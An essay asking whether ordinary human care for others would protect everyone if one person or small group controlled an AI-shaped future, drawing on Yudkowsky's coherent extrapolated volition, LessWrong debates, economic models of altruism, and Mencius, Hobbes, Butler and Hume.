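# Care for others in human values, and whether it protects people who lack control of a shared future

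## The claim that care for others would protect people without control

Most people care, at least a little, how life goes for others. Some writers on artificial intelligence and the long-term future argue from this that even if one person or a small group came to control everything, the outcome would still take everyone else into account to some degree, because the people in control would want it to. The *controller* is the person or small group whose choices determine how a shared future goes. The *other-regarding component* is the part of a person's values that gives weight, for its own sake, to how things go for others or to what they want. An employer who looks after workers' health only to keep them working has not shown this component.

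Suppose one woman owns every farm, mine and power station on Earth, and machines do all her work and provide all her security. Eight billion other people live on her land. Their votes don't bind her, a strike wouldn't hurt her, and they have no army, so what they eat depends on what she wants. If she wants things only for herself, they get whatever she has no use for, which may be nothing. If she also wants other people to have what *they* want, some of the farms will keep feeding them.

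Past rulers were never quite in her position, because they needed soldiers, tax collectors and harvests, and so had to keep at least some of their subjects willing to cooperate. Advanced AI has made the case a practical question, because machines that could work, plan and fight on one person's instructions would end that need. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) was already planning for a version of this case, in which a few programmers decide what a machine far more capable than any human should aim at, and the rest of humanity lives with the result.

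### The premises

In steps, the argument needs six premises:

1. Nearly everyone has an other-regarding component.
2. Its object is what other people themselves prefer.
3. It reaches everyone, including strangers.
4. It survives power and reflection.
5. Ill will (valuing another's loss or suffering for its own sake) does not outweigh it.
6. It is large enough to change outcomes.

Premise 1 describes a population, so evidence that nearly everyone cares about others applies to the woman with the farms only to the extent that she resembles a random member of that population, and people who end up in control may not. The closest laboratory counterpart to her position is the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum of money with another who has no say. A player who cared only about their own money would keep all of it, so giving any away is a rough first sign of an other-regarding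 component.

Her care might be real and still fail to protect people. She might want people to flourish and therefore close their churches, forbid them sugar and move their fishing villages inland. That is paternalism, giving people what one thinks is good for them instead of what they prefer, and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have disagreed about how far ordinary human care avoids it. Or she might care only about people in the country she grew up in, in which case the argument holds only for them. Premise 4 is also a forecast, and she may care today but stop caring after ten years of flattery, or after a century of thinking about what matters.

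A little ill will can undo a lot of kindness. In a 2023 note added to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, Yudkowsky imagined a hostile agent doing a hundred units of harm with the resources a friendly agent needs to do one unit of good. He was considering many people bargaining, and the numbers are only illustrative, but the asymmetry also applies to a single controller. At that ratio, if she spends equal resources on each of a hundred people, wishing ninety-nine of them well and hating one, she does 99 units of good and 100 units of harm.

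Premise 6 depends on the difference between weight in values and weight in outcomes. *Weight in values* is how much a person's care for others matters relative to everything else they value. *Weight in outcomes* is how much others' preferences change what happens. The two can differ because a weak preference can settle a decision when nothing else is at stake, and a fairly strong one can be outweighed every time by something stronger.

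For the argument to show that everyone would be protected, all six premises must be true of the same person. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true of a given controller, and the six were independent, all of them would be true only about 53 per cent of the time. They are surely not independent, since someone with broad sympathies is probably also less prone to ill will, so this figure is only an illustration. Still, someone who finds every premise likely may have much less reason to accept the conclusion than they think.

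### Some weight, enough weight, secure weight

Writers on the subject also tend to treat three different conclusions as one: that other people would get some weight, that they would get enough weight to live well, and that their weight would be secure.

A controller who chooses between two equally attractive sites for a palace by picking the one that displaces fewer families gives those families some weight, but they may still be hungry. For people to live well, either she must spend resources on them that she could have used otherwise, or meeting their needs must take so little of what she owns that even faint concern is enough. Much of the optimism about this argument rests on the hope that the second condition will hold.

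Security is protection that holds even if the controller changes her mind or is replaced. Suppose she feeds and houses everyone generously for thirty years, then dies and leaves it all to a nephew. The premises are some reassurance to the eight billion, since he probably cares about people too, but that is still a prediction about what he will want. Security requires a constraint on what he can do, whatever he wants. More evidence of human kindness would improve the prediction without creating that constraint. Kindness could, however, lead her to create one, for instance by handing over the farms to her subjects. They could then rely on ownership, and her feelings would matter much less.

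### Extrapolated values and CEV

Defenders of the argument mostly rest it on powerful people's *extrapolated values* rather than on what those people want now. A person's extrapolated values are what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the person they wish to be.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. In the Arbital article's example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so the helpful thing is to bring the lemonade. The article lists three directions for extrapolating a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more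 self-knowledge, with some added self-control.

The last of these matters most for people at someone else's mercy. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. The example is encouraging, but it works because Fred already disapproves of his own hatred. Extrapolation applies a person's own standards more thoroughly, and nothing in the story would protect Steve if Fred were proud of hating him.

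Yudkowsky was wary of people extrapolating one another's volition. He advised against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's volition while that person protested. He also named three things that can make an extrapolation doubtful: *spread*, when the result is unpredictable; *muddle*, when the person's wishes contradict each other; and *distance*, when the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

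Yudkowsky's proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), is that a superintelligent machine should extrapolate what all of humanity would want, including how people would influence each other as they matured, and act where the results agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Preventing something should also take less consensus than bringing something about. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a first step that could replace itself with another arrangement if humanity turned out to want one.

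Some later writers use "CEV" for the extrapolated values of one individual, which is confusing because the two meanings differ greatly for a person without control. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, that person's wishes enter the calculation directly. If the machine extrapolates only the controller's values, that person's wishes count only to the extent that the controller cares about them.

The original proposal still depends on human kindness. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would become nice on reflection. The other 80 per cent might then approve a rule letting anyone with a computer create sentient beings and torture them, since the rule would not harm the people approving it, or might vote to disenfranchise the 20 per cent. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it. He declined to rule it out with a bill of rights, which he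 thought would amount to the programmers taking over the world, but he was willing to give somebody an off switch.

### Whether one person would be enough

In the LessWrong post *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, cousin_it asked how anybody could sincerely want to build an AI that fulfils something other than their own volition. If Yudkowsky, who invented CEV, wants a machine to infer humanity's best wishes and act on them, the machine could look at him alone and infer his best idea for doing so, which raises the question of why it should extrapolate everyone.

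The reasoning applies to any controller. Her values already include whatever concern she has for other people, so if the machine extrapolates her alone, their preferences count to the extent that she cares about them. If she already gives their wishes full weight, adding them to the calculation changes nothing. Otherwise, adding them gives them more say than she wants them to have, and she has no reason of her own to do that.

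This seems sound as a point about what she should choose given her values. But "enough" means enough by her own standards. If strangers count for a thousandth of what she cares about, then extrapolating her values alone gives them a thousandth of the weight, even when the procedure works perfectly. The eight billion get nothing from it beyond what already followed from the six premises. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote that he highly values other people getting what they want, "among many other values that I hold", and that there are things he would decline to help people get even if they coherently wanted them. A future built from his values alone would presumably depart from humanity's wishes wherever those other values outweighed this one.

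He had also given reasons for including everyone. He wrote that programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and that a plan that favours its makers gives people a motive to fight over who makes it. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers building such a machine, and resolved to follow it himself. He could not expect them to extrapolate only his volition, and they could not expect him to extrapolate only the volition of Muslims, so both would settle on everyone. cousin_it thinks these reasons change nothing, because anyone who sincerely holds them already has them in their volition, where the machine would find them.

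The commenter jimrandomh gave cousin_it a better answer. One person's volition might well include an instruction to serve everybody, but it also includes much else that is poorly understood, and some of that is likely to make things worse. The person might also have a stroke shortly before the machine reads their mind. Both are security problems, because if one mind is the only input, nothing corrects its flaws before they affect the future.

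Other replies on the same page didn't rely on goodwill. Perplexed, a commenter, argued that people get more of what they want by joining coalitions, even if they have to work for other members' goals too, and that even a mad scientist in a basement needs other people's agreement once he needs funding. DanArmak answered that this justifies far less than CEV. If ten people help or fund Yudkowsky, the eleven can agree to take an eleventh of the universe each and leave everyone else out. That seems right, and it is bad for people without control, who by definition have nothing to withhold.

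One participant, TheOtherDave, did consider the question as someone who would have no control. He told cousin_it's readers that if he thought Yudkowsky could build a machine that optimised the world for Yudkowsky's own stable preferences, he would enthusiastically fund it, because he saw no reason to expect those preferences to leave him worse off than he was. This is nearly the pure form of the claim that goodwill would protect people without control. However, he was comparing that future with the present state of the world. He was also judging a particular man whose writing he could read, and people rarely get to choose who controls them on that basis.

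The later Arbital article concedes much of the one-person argument. Its reasons for not extrapolating animals include that extrapolated humans will realise if including them is a good idea and do it anyway, and that one can care about a creature's welfare without giving its possibly horrible wishes a vote. It admits that, on their own, both reasons would equally justify an AI project in extrapolating only its own contributors. The article distinguishes the rest of humanity from animals mainly because humans can object, by withdrawing support or getting angry. It adds that "everyone alive" is an easy line for rivals to agree on.

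Small children and uncontacted tribes can do none of that. The article still includes them, partly because they will also live in the future and ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems worse than ignoring those of the dead, and partly because their relatives might take offence. The point about relatives again relies on somebody's power, and the other reasons rely on the goodwill of whoever draws up the list.

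Oliver Habryka defends the argument in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). He expects the extrapolated values of almost any human to fill the future with flourishing beings, though he allows that these might be the controller's own copies or children. Tom Davidson doubts the argument in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, because people willing to seize power are more likely than others to have dark-triad traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy) and may be vengeful or sadistic. If he is right, premise 1 could be true of nearly everyone except the person who seizes power. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a February 2026 conversation with Rob Wiblin that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor.

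## How much weight in values is needed to change outcomes

How much a controller gives to others depends mostly on how quickly extra resources lose their value to her. She can care very little about others and still give them nearly everything, or care a good deal and give them almost nothing. A short economic model makes this relationship exact.

### Dividing the world's output

Take again the woman who owns every farm, mine and power station, and round the number of other people up to ten billion. She has one unit of resources to divide, which stands for everything the world produces in a year. She keeps an amount c and gives x to each of the N others, so c + Nx = 1. She picks the division that makes this sum as large as possible:

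(1 − a)·u(c) + (a/N)·Σu(x)

The function u gives the utility a person gets from their resources, utility being the economists' term for how well things go for someone by their own standards. Σ adds up the utility of the N other people. Her weight in values is a, the share of her concern that goes to everyone else combined. At a = 0 she is completely selfish, and at a = ½ she cares as much about everyone else combined as about herself.

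*A Theory of Social Interactions* (Becker, 1974) describes families in much the same way. One member, the "head", cares enough about the others to give them part of his income. Becker concluded that the head would choose the same division even with dictatorial power over the family, because his own utility partly depends on what the others consume. This is true only if the head is already giving. A head who thinks his wife has too much gives her nothing, and with dictatorial power he would take some of what she has. This exception doesn't apply to the woman with the farms, because she starts out owning everything.

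The examples below use a weight of one millionth, a figure Paul Christiano has used in arguing about how much difference slight care for others would make. Few people care so little about others. A woman with this weight, if she were exactly as rich as everybody else, would pay at most one cent to give every other person on Earth $10,000.

She gives until the last dollar she keeps is worth as much to her as the same dollar given to one other person. Keeping it is worth (1 − a)·u′(c) to her, where u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little extra, and giving it is worth (a/N)·u′(x). *Altruism in Networks* (Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet, 2016) derives the same condition for friends who send each other money: a giver stops when her own marginal utility equals the recipient's multiplied by how much she cares about the recipient.

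Now suppose that marginal utility is c^(−γ). The number γ measures curvature, or how fast extra resources lose their value as someone gets richer. At γ = 1, a person ten times as rich gets a tenth as much out of an extra dollar. At γ = 2 she gets a hundredth as much, and at γ = 0.5 about a third. Putting this into the condition gives what each other person has relative to the controller:

x/c = (a / (N(1 − a)))^(1/γ)

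Multiplying by N gives what all the others have together, relative to her:

Nx/c = N^(1 − 1/γ) · (a/(1 − a))^(1/γ)

The table shows this for a = one millionth and N = ten billion. Its last column assumes the world produces $100 trillion a year.

| γ | One other person, relative to her | All others together, relative to her | Each other person's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁻³² | 10⁻²² | effectively nothing |
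| 1 | 10⁻¹⁶ | one millionth | 1 cent |
| 1.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 0.2 | about $1,800 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | about 100 | about $9,900 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 46,000 | about $10,000 |

Her care for others is the same in every row, but at γ = 1 the others starve, and at γ = 2 she keeps about 1 per cent of the world's output and they share the rest.

### Why curvature matters more than the weight

Suppose a person places a total weight of one millionth on the welfare of others, split among ten billion people, so that each gets 10⁻¹⁶. She will give a stranger a dollar only if it benefits the stranger at least 10¹⁶ times as much as it would benefit her. This can happen if she is much richer than the stranger, and how much richer she must be depends on γ, the curvature of utility. At γ = 2, the value of a dollar falls with the square of wealth, so she must be a hundred million times as rich. At γ = 1 she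 must be 10¹⁶ times as rich, and at γ = 0.5 she must be 10³² times as rich.

Changing a has much less effect than changing γ. At γ = 2, multiplying a by 100 raises the others' total only tenfold relative to hers, and even a weight of one ten-billionth would leave them with as much in total as she keeps. For the others to do as well at γ = 1 as they do in the table at γ = 2, a would have to rise from one millionth to about 99 per cent. How they fare therefore depends less on how much she cares about them than on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to her as she gets richer.

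Economists can estimate γ from how people with ordinary incomes save, insure themselves and gamble, but they have no such evidence for someone who owns a planet. The value she places on extra resources might fall steeply up to a few billion dollars, then level off once she starts considering projects that only a planet's owner could attempt.

The formulas give shares of output, which stay the same as the world gets richer, while the amount each person receives grows. If machines made the economy a million times larger, the one cent a year at γ = 1 would become $10,000. She would still keep all but a millionth of everything, and the others would live about as well as they do in the row for γ = 2 today. So a tiny share can be enough to live on if the economy grows enormously and the share holds steady.

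The model also has the odd implication that people can acquire property from the giver without becoming richer. In *The Economics of Altruism*, the economist David Friedman writes that the altruist divides "the combined income" of giver and beneficiary. Becker concluded that moving income from one to the other changes nothing as long as the gifts continue. Suppose γ = 2 and each of the ten billion acquires a field worth $3,000 a year from the controller's holdings. She cuts her yearly gift to each from about $9,900 to about $6,900, so nobody has more income than before, and the field adds only security.

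### One weight for everyone, or a weight for each person

A weight of "one millionth" can mean two different things, and the choice between them can change the answer by a factor of ten billion. The model above gives the controller a single weight and splits it among everybody. The online essay *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* instead uses a separate weight for each person, measured against a weight of 1 for oneself. One of its examples is a mother who gives a weight of one half to her partner and to each of her children, and one ten-thousandth to each stranger, which is just enough for her to die to save ten thousand strangers.

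If each person has weight w, the others together receive N·w^(1/γ) times what the controller keeps. When w is one millionth and γ = 1, they receive ten thousand times what she keeps, compared with a millionth of it before. Even at γ = 0.5, they receive about 1 per cent of what she keeps.

Neither version describes people very well. Concern for strangers probably grows with their number, but much more slowly than the number does. The mother in the essay gives ten billion strangers a combined weight a million times greater than her own, and hardly anyone who might die for ten thousand strangers lives as though that were true. A fixed total weight, however, implies that if there were another billion hungry people, the controller's total concern would stay the same and each person would get less of it. Where someone's concern falls between the two versions can matter as much as whether they call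 themselves generous.

A related problem arises when a small group is in control. In the essay's example, a country has ten million rich people, each a hundred times as wealthy as any of ten million poor people abroad, and γ = 1. A citizen who weighs each other person at less than 1/100 won't send $100 of her own to a poor person. But she will support a law that takes $100 from every rich citizen, including her, and gives it to the poor, unless her weight is below roughly 10⁻⁹, because the law helps ten million people for each $100 it costs her. Most people's weights for strangers might well fall between these two thresholds.

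Applied to control of the future, this means that a group can be worse for everyone else than one person. Suppose a hundred people hold equal shares of the world, each with a = one millionth and γ = 2. Bourlès and colleagues point out that gifts from different givers substitute for one another, because each giver gives less when a friend already receives money from somebody else. If the hundred decide separately, each stops giving as soon as she is only a hundred million times as rich as a stranger, no matter whose money brought the strangers up to that level. The strangers end up with half of the world's output, instead of the 99 per cent that one controller would have left them. If the hundred can bind themselves to give together, the strangers get about 91 per cent. An agreement among the controllers therefore helps people who have no part in making it, but it doesn't fully make up for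 having a hundred selfish people to satisfy first. (None of this counts the other reasons for preferring a group, such as the chance that its members restrain each other.)

### Wants that run out and projects that don't

Satiation is the point beyond which someone gains nothing from spending more resources on themselves. Suppose the woman with the farms wants only a palace, a large staff of gardeners and the best doctors alive. Once she has them, another dollar spent on herself is worth nothing to her. Another dollar for someone else is still worth something if a is above zero, so she gives everything she has left to other people. She gives the same amount whether a is one part in a trillion or one part in ten.

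Bourlès and colleagues work out a gradual version, in which marginal utility falls exponentially, and find that a giver's consumption can exceed the recipient's by at most a fixed amount, which depends on how much the giver cares. If each extra $10,000 of yearly income cuts the value of a further dollar by 63 per cent, and a = one millionth is split among ten billion people, the controller would live on at most about $368,000 a year more than anybody else. If the economy grew a hundredfold, to an average income of $1 million, the maximum gap would still be about $368,000, or 37 per cent of the average income.

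Much of the optimism about faint care comes from this case, which requires the controller to have satisfied every want that competes with helping others for her resources. A limit on how many palaces one person can enjoy is not enough, because some wants are about rank and have no limit. Becker modelled envy as a willingness to give up resources in order to lower someone else's position. A controller who wants to stand as far as possible above everyone else never has resources to spare, because each gift she makes reduces her lead.

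Once she has satisfied her strong wants, her slight concern for strangers no longer competes with her love of luxury, but it still competes with her other slight wishes, such as leaving the forests empty and carving her mother's face into the Moon. If her concern for strangers has a weight of one millionth, it would easily outweigh wishes with a weight of one billionth. But if she has a dozen other wishes that also have a weight of one millionth, strangers might get a thirteenth of the surplus or less.

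The worst case for other people is a project that never gets less valuable to the controller as it grows. Let p be the resources she puts into it and k the value she places on each unit, and let other people's benefit be logarithmic (γ = 1). She now maximises (1 − a)·k·p + (a/N)·Σln(x). A unit spent on the project is always worth (1 − a)·k to her, and a unit given to one person is worth a/(Nx), so she stops giving when

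x = a / (N(1 − a)k)

The formula doesn't include the size of the economy, so all growth in output goes to the project. Suppose her values lead her to give each of the ten billion people $1,000 a year out of an output of $100 trillion, or 10 per cent of the total. After the economy has grown a thousandfold, they still get $1,000 each, but their share has fallen to 0.01 per cent. If she comes to value the project twice as highly, they get $500 each.

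A benevolent controller could also have a project like this, such as the future full of flourishing beings that Oliver Habryka expects. Twice the resources can support twice as many beings, so the project is linear for someone who values each new being as much as the last. The people already alive would then compete with it for resources. They might still do well, since the fixed amount could be a million dollars a year as easily as a thousand, but growth would no longer help them.

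Both limiting cases follow from a more general rule. As the world gets richer, other people's share approaches 100% if the controller's marginal utility falls faster than theirs. Their share approaches zero if hers falls more slowly, although the amount each of them gets can keep rising. For example, if γ is 1 for her and 2 for them, what they get grows tenfold each time what she keeps grows a hundredfold.

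Some decisions can't be divided between her and everyone else. Suppose she wants the whole world to speak one language, and everyone else would rather keep their own. If she gives everyone else's interests a total weight of one millionth, she lets them keep their languages only if her stake in the matter is less than about a millionth of an average person's stake. Diminishing returns don't help them here, because a small part of a language policy wouldn't give her most of what she wants. She might make ten billion people rich and still overrule them on every question she has an opinion about. Their weight in outcomes would then be very large if measured in resources, but could be close to zero if measured in preferences satisfied.

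### Sympathy that passes through other people

So far the controller has cared about how each person's own life goes. Premise 2 is about what other people *want*, and most people want things for their friends, their children and sometimes their enemies. If she cares whether they get what they want, she has some reason to help the people they love and harm the people they hate.

Suppose she weighs her brother Ben's satisfaction at 0.1, counting her own life as 1, and Ben weighs his friend Carla at 0.1. Write u for how someone's own life goes and U for their satisfaction overall:

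U(Ben) = u(Ben) + 0.1·u(Carla)

U(controller) = u(controller) + 0.1·U(Ben)

Substituting the first line into the second gives Carla a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the controller's values, though the two may never have met. Bourlès and colleagues show that whenever people care about their friends' overall satisfaction, they also end up caring about their friends' friends. The effect weakens quickly with distance. If everyone has five friends and gives each a weight of 0.1, a person six steps away gets a weight of one millionth, and everyone at that distance combined gets less than 0.02.

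Money can reach Carla even if the controller cares only about Ben's own life. Bourlès and colleagues give a large role to intermediaries, who pass on to poorer friends part of what they receive from richer ones. The controller gives to Ben until her marginal utility is a tenth of his, and Ben gives to Carla until his is a tenth of hers. Carla ends up with as much as if the controller had given her a weight of 0.01 directly, which at γ = 2 is a tenth of what the controller keeps. This works only if Ben receives something he can give away. If the controller provides meals and medical care instead of money, nothing reaches the people whom only her beneficiaries care about.

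Hatred carries over in the same way. If Ben hates Carla and gives her a weight of −0.5, the controller's care for Ben gives Carla a weight of 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05. The controller has nothing against Carla but would accept a small loss to make Carla's life worse, because that would please Ben. The controller would have to give Carla a direct weight of at least 0.05 to keep her total weight from being negative.

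This could be very dangerous for anyone who is widely disliked. Suppose the controller gives all ten billion people equal weight, and one man is slightly disliked by everyone else. An average dislike of one ten-billionth is enough to cancel his weight, and anything stronger makes it negative. Caring more about people in general doesn't help him, since it proportionally increases the weight of those who dislike him. Faint goodwill from everybody would protect him as effectively as faint dislike endangers him, so his safety depends on the balance of feeling towards him. Members of a despised minority would be safer under a controller who cared only about how people's own lives went, or who refused to count hostile wishes.

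### When mutual care has no solution

Once people care about each other's satisfaction, the definitions can go in circles. The controller's satisfaction depends on Ben's, which depends on hers. If she weighs him at p and he weighs her at q, then

U(controller) = (u(controller) + p·u(Ben)) / (1 − pq)

as long as pq is less than 1. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Taking into account another's preferences* worked this out and was surprised by it, because q drops out of the decision. Ben's love for her makes all the numbers larger by the same factor, so she still does whatever makes u(controller) + p·u(Ben) as large as possible. The commenter read the limit on pq as a picture of two people who each care too much about what the other wants, and so never settle on what to do.

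Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, collect simple examples of what can go wrong when each person's utility depends on the other's. If each of two people has a utility equal to 1 plus the other's, each utility must be one greater than the other, so there is no solution. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, there are two solutions, 0 for both and 1 for both, and their circumstances don't determine whether the pair is happy or miserable. If each counts the other's satisfaction double, there is exactly one solution, but it is absurd because both people become less satisfied whenever either of their lives improves.

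Ray and Vohra take that last example from the economist David Pearce, who explained it by tracing how each person's feelings affect the other's. When her life gets worse by 1, her satisfaction falls by 1, so Ben's falls by 2, so hers falls by 4 more, and this never settles down. A system makes sense only if each round of reactions is smaller than the last. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, worked out when systems of this kind give everyone definite preferences about who gets what. For people who wish each other well, Bourlès and colleagues state the condition using a table of everyone's weights for everyone else. The table's largest eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which repeated rounds of reaction multiply feelings, must be below 1. It is always below 1 if each person's weights for others add up to less than 1. If some people hate others, the same limit is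 still enough when applied to the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs.

This is a severe limit in a large population. If ten billion people all weighed one another's overall satisfaction at more than one ten-billionth, the system would have no sensible solution. If they all weighed strangers at one ten-thousandth, as the mother does, they would exceed the limit by a factor of a million. The essay that describes the mother avoids this problem by having people care about one another's personal utility, which excludes their feelings about third parties. A participant in *Taking into account another's preferences* defended something similar as a description of human beings, suspecting that people care about each other's happiness and well-being, and perhaps can't care about each other's utility functions as such.

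The repair creates a problem for the argument about control. A Catholic may want her grandchildren to be Catholic more than she wants anything for herself. A controller who cares only about how people's own lives go counts that wish only for the pleasure or distress it causes. The controller can instead count such wishes in full and still have coherent values, but only if everyone's concern for everyone else is fairly weak in total. She then also has to decide what to do about the hatreds that come with those wishes.

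Where the system does have a single, stable solution, Ray and Vohra prove that every equilibrium is Pareto optimal if people affect one another only through how satisfied they are. This holds for hatred as well as love. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own actions. An outcome is Pareto optimal when nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The result does not guarantee that people without control receive anything, because a world in which a perfectly selfish controller keeps everything is Pareto optimal, since any gift would leave her worse off.

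### What the model takes for granted

The numbers above depend on utilities being comparable between people. Nothing in a person's choices fixes the units of their utility, so a weight of one millionth has no meaning without a choice of scale. If other people's utility is measured in units a thousand times smaller, the same controller has a weight of one billionth. The model settles this by giving everyone the same function u, which assumes that a dollar does as much for one poor person as for any other. A man who needs expensive medicine to stay alive therefore gets the same x as his healthy neighbour, and dies. A controller who cared about both of them would presumably notice the difference, but she cannot act on it in this model.

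It also assumes that her values add up, so that enough of one good thing always makes up for the loss of another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this way of representing human values because some of them may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Many people would refuse to let a child starve for any number of palaces, and they don't think of this as weighing one against the other. If the controller feels that way about hunger, she feeds everybody before building anything, and neither γ nor a affects whether they eat. If she feels that way about her religion, she may spend all of the world's output on cathedrals even though she sincerely cares about the people who go without.

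## Philosophers on sympathy and its limits

A controller who gives other people no weight has no reason to leave them anything, even if extra wealth quickly loses its value to her. The Chinese philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, thought that nobody is like that. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi’s Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018) quotes the selfish motives he ruled out: getting in with the child's parents, winning fame among neighbours and friends, and disliking the sound of the child's cries. Because the sight is sudden, the person has no time to work out an advantage. But Mencius doesn't say that everyone who felt this compassion would run to the well.

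Mencius thought a ruler could govern with compassion. In *The Book of Mencius*, he says the ancient kings could not bear to see others suffer, and so they governed compassionately. But he also knew King Xuan of Qi, who saw a frightened ox being led to sacrifice, couldn't bear it, and told his servants to use a sheep instead. Mencius pointed out that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. He then asked why the king's kindness reached an ox but not his own subjects, and told him he was able to help them but unwilling. Xuan had both power and compassion, but his people went without because he had not extended his compassion to them. Even if everyone can become fully benevolent by cultivating this first reaction over time, as on one reading described in *Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6*, a king can choose not to cultivate it.

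### The case that all motives are selfish

Psychological egoism is the view that people's ultimate motives are always self-interested. Egoists can accept that people rescue children, but they deny that people do it for the children's sake. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Thomas Hobbes explained charity as enjoyment of one's own power. He argued that nothing proves a man's power better than the ability to satisfy other people's desires as well as his own. He thought pity comes from imagining the same calamity happening to oneself. His biographer John Aubrey reports that Hobbes once gave money to an old beggar and explained that the man's misery had pained him, so the alms eased them both.

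Scholars dispute whether Hobbes thought all motives selfish, because his *Leviathan* (1651) defines benevolence as the desire of good to another. His political argument depends only on the weaker claim that people can't stake their lives on the kindness of strangers. In *Leviathan*, peace is worth having for everyone because the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies. The woman with the farms has nothing to fear from anyone, so Hobbes's reason for keeping the peace doesn't apply to her.

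Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch doctor living in London, used an example much like Mencius's in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714). He describes a baby about to fall into a fire and says there is no merit in saving it, because we do so only to spare ourselves the pain of watching it fall. This also accounts for everything in Mencius's story of the well. Mencius ruled out the noise of the child's crying as a motive, but not the pain of watching, and a rescuer who feels that pain may not be able to tell whether they acted for the child's sake or to end their own distress.

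If Mandeville is right, the woman with the farms can end her distress at the sight of hungry people either by feeding them or by building a wall to hide them, and the wall is cheaper. If Hobbes's account of charity is right, she will give whatever best displays her power, which may have little to do with what people want. The egoism debate therefore matters a great deal here, even though an egoist and an altruist might behave identically when they see a child about to fall into a well.

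### Butler's reply

The classic answer to the view that people help others only for the pleasure of it comes from Joseph Butler, an English clergyman who published his sermons in 1726. *Upon the Love of Our Neighbour* distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular passions such as hunger, ambition and compassion, each of which aims at some external thing. Happiness comes from getting the things these passions aim at, so someone with only self-love would have nothing to be happy about. Food pleases a hungry man and a stone wouldn't, because he already has an appetite for food. The pleasure therefore depends on an earlier desire for something other than pleasure, and rescuers' feeling good afterwards doesn't show that they acted for the feeling.

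Butler's argument refutes the lazy kind of egoism ("you enjoyed helping, so you did it for yourself"), but it is much weaker against Mandeville. Elliott Sober, in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992), pointed out that a desire for food can come before the pleasure of eating, as Butler requires, and still be only a means to that pleasure. A man might want bread because he wants his hunger pangs to stop. Some pleasures also need no earlier desire, such as the pleasure of unexpectedly smelling lilac. Butler shows that people want things other than pleasure, but not that they want any of them for their own sake.

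Butler's argument also implies that if compassion is disinterested in his sense, hatred is too, which is bad for anyone relying on goodwill. Revenge also aims at something external, another person's misery, and people have ruined themselves for it.

Butler is more convincing when he argues with Hobbes directly. In notes to the *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, he observes that people are often glad when someone else gives their friend a benefit they couldn't have provided themselves, which love of one's own power can't explain. He also argues that if pity were fear for oneself, the most compassionate people would be the most fearful, which they plainly are not. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), adds that a man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth, although he can't imagine suffering her pains in his own person. Together these arguments seem enough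 to refute Hobbes's account of pity. They don't refute Mandeville's, because pain at the sight of suffering requires neither power nor fear.

The philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who thought benevolence was the source of all virtue, had a better reply to Mandeville. If pity aimed only at ending our own pain, he wrote, we would shut our eyes, run away or think about something else, but people often crowd towards the sufferer. Psychologists later built experiments around much the same test. Hutcheson also imagined God telling a good man that he is about to be annihilated, and letting him choose whether his children, friends and country will be happy or miserable afterwards. The man would surely choose their happiness, even though he would feel nothing about the result.

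An egoist can answer that the man enjoys the thought of his children's happiness in his last moment. To test this, suppose he must choose between dying in the false belief that his children are safe and dying in grief, wrongly believing they are lost. A father who picks the second wants his children to be safe, not just to believe they are. Most parents would probably say they would pick the second.

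Egoism is probably false as a theory of everyone, since a single disinterested father is enough to refute it. But the argument that care for others protects people who lack control works only if nearly everyone cares about strangers. Hutcheson's best example concerns the people a man loves most, and a crowd may gather around an injured stranger partly out of curiosity.

### How a feeling passes from one person to another

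David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), explains how another person's suffering can affect us. We perceive only the signs of someone's feeling, in their voice and gestures, and from these we infer the feeling and form an idea of it. The idea then becomes so lively that it turns into the feeling itself. In Book II, Hume traces this liveliness to the constant, vivid awareness each of us has of ourselves. Some of that vividness passes to our ideas of what others feel when they resemble us, live near us or are related to us. We can also infer a feeling from its causes. Hume says that the sight of surgical instruments laid out and irons heating would fill him with pity and terror even before the operation began.

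He calls this process *sympathy*, and it is closer to contagion than to goodwill. Feelings spread between people much as one plucked string sets others vibrating. Sympathy alone doesn't answer Mandeville, because someone who has caught a stranger's pain may only want to be rid of it. It also depends on the other person being close or vividly described. Hume grants that under these conditions the misery of any human, or any creature that can feel, affects us to some degree, but he denies that this amounts to a love of mankind "merely as such".

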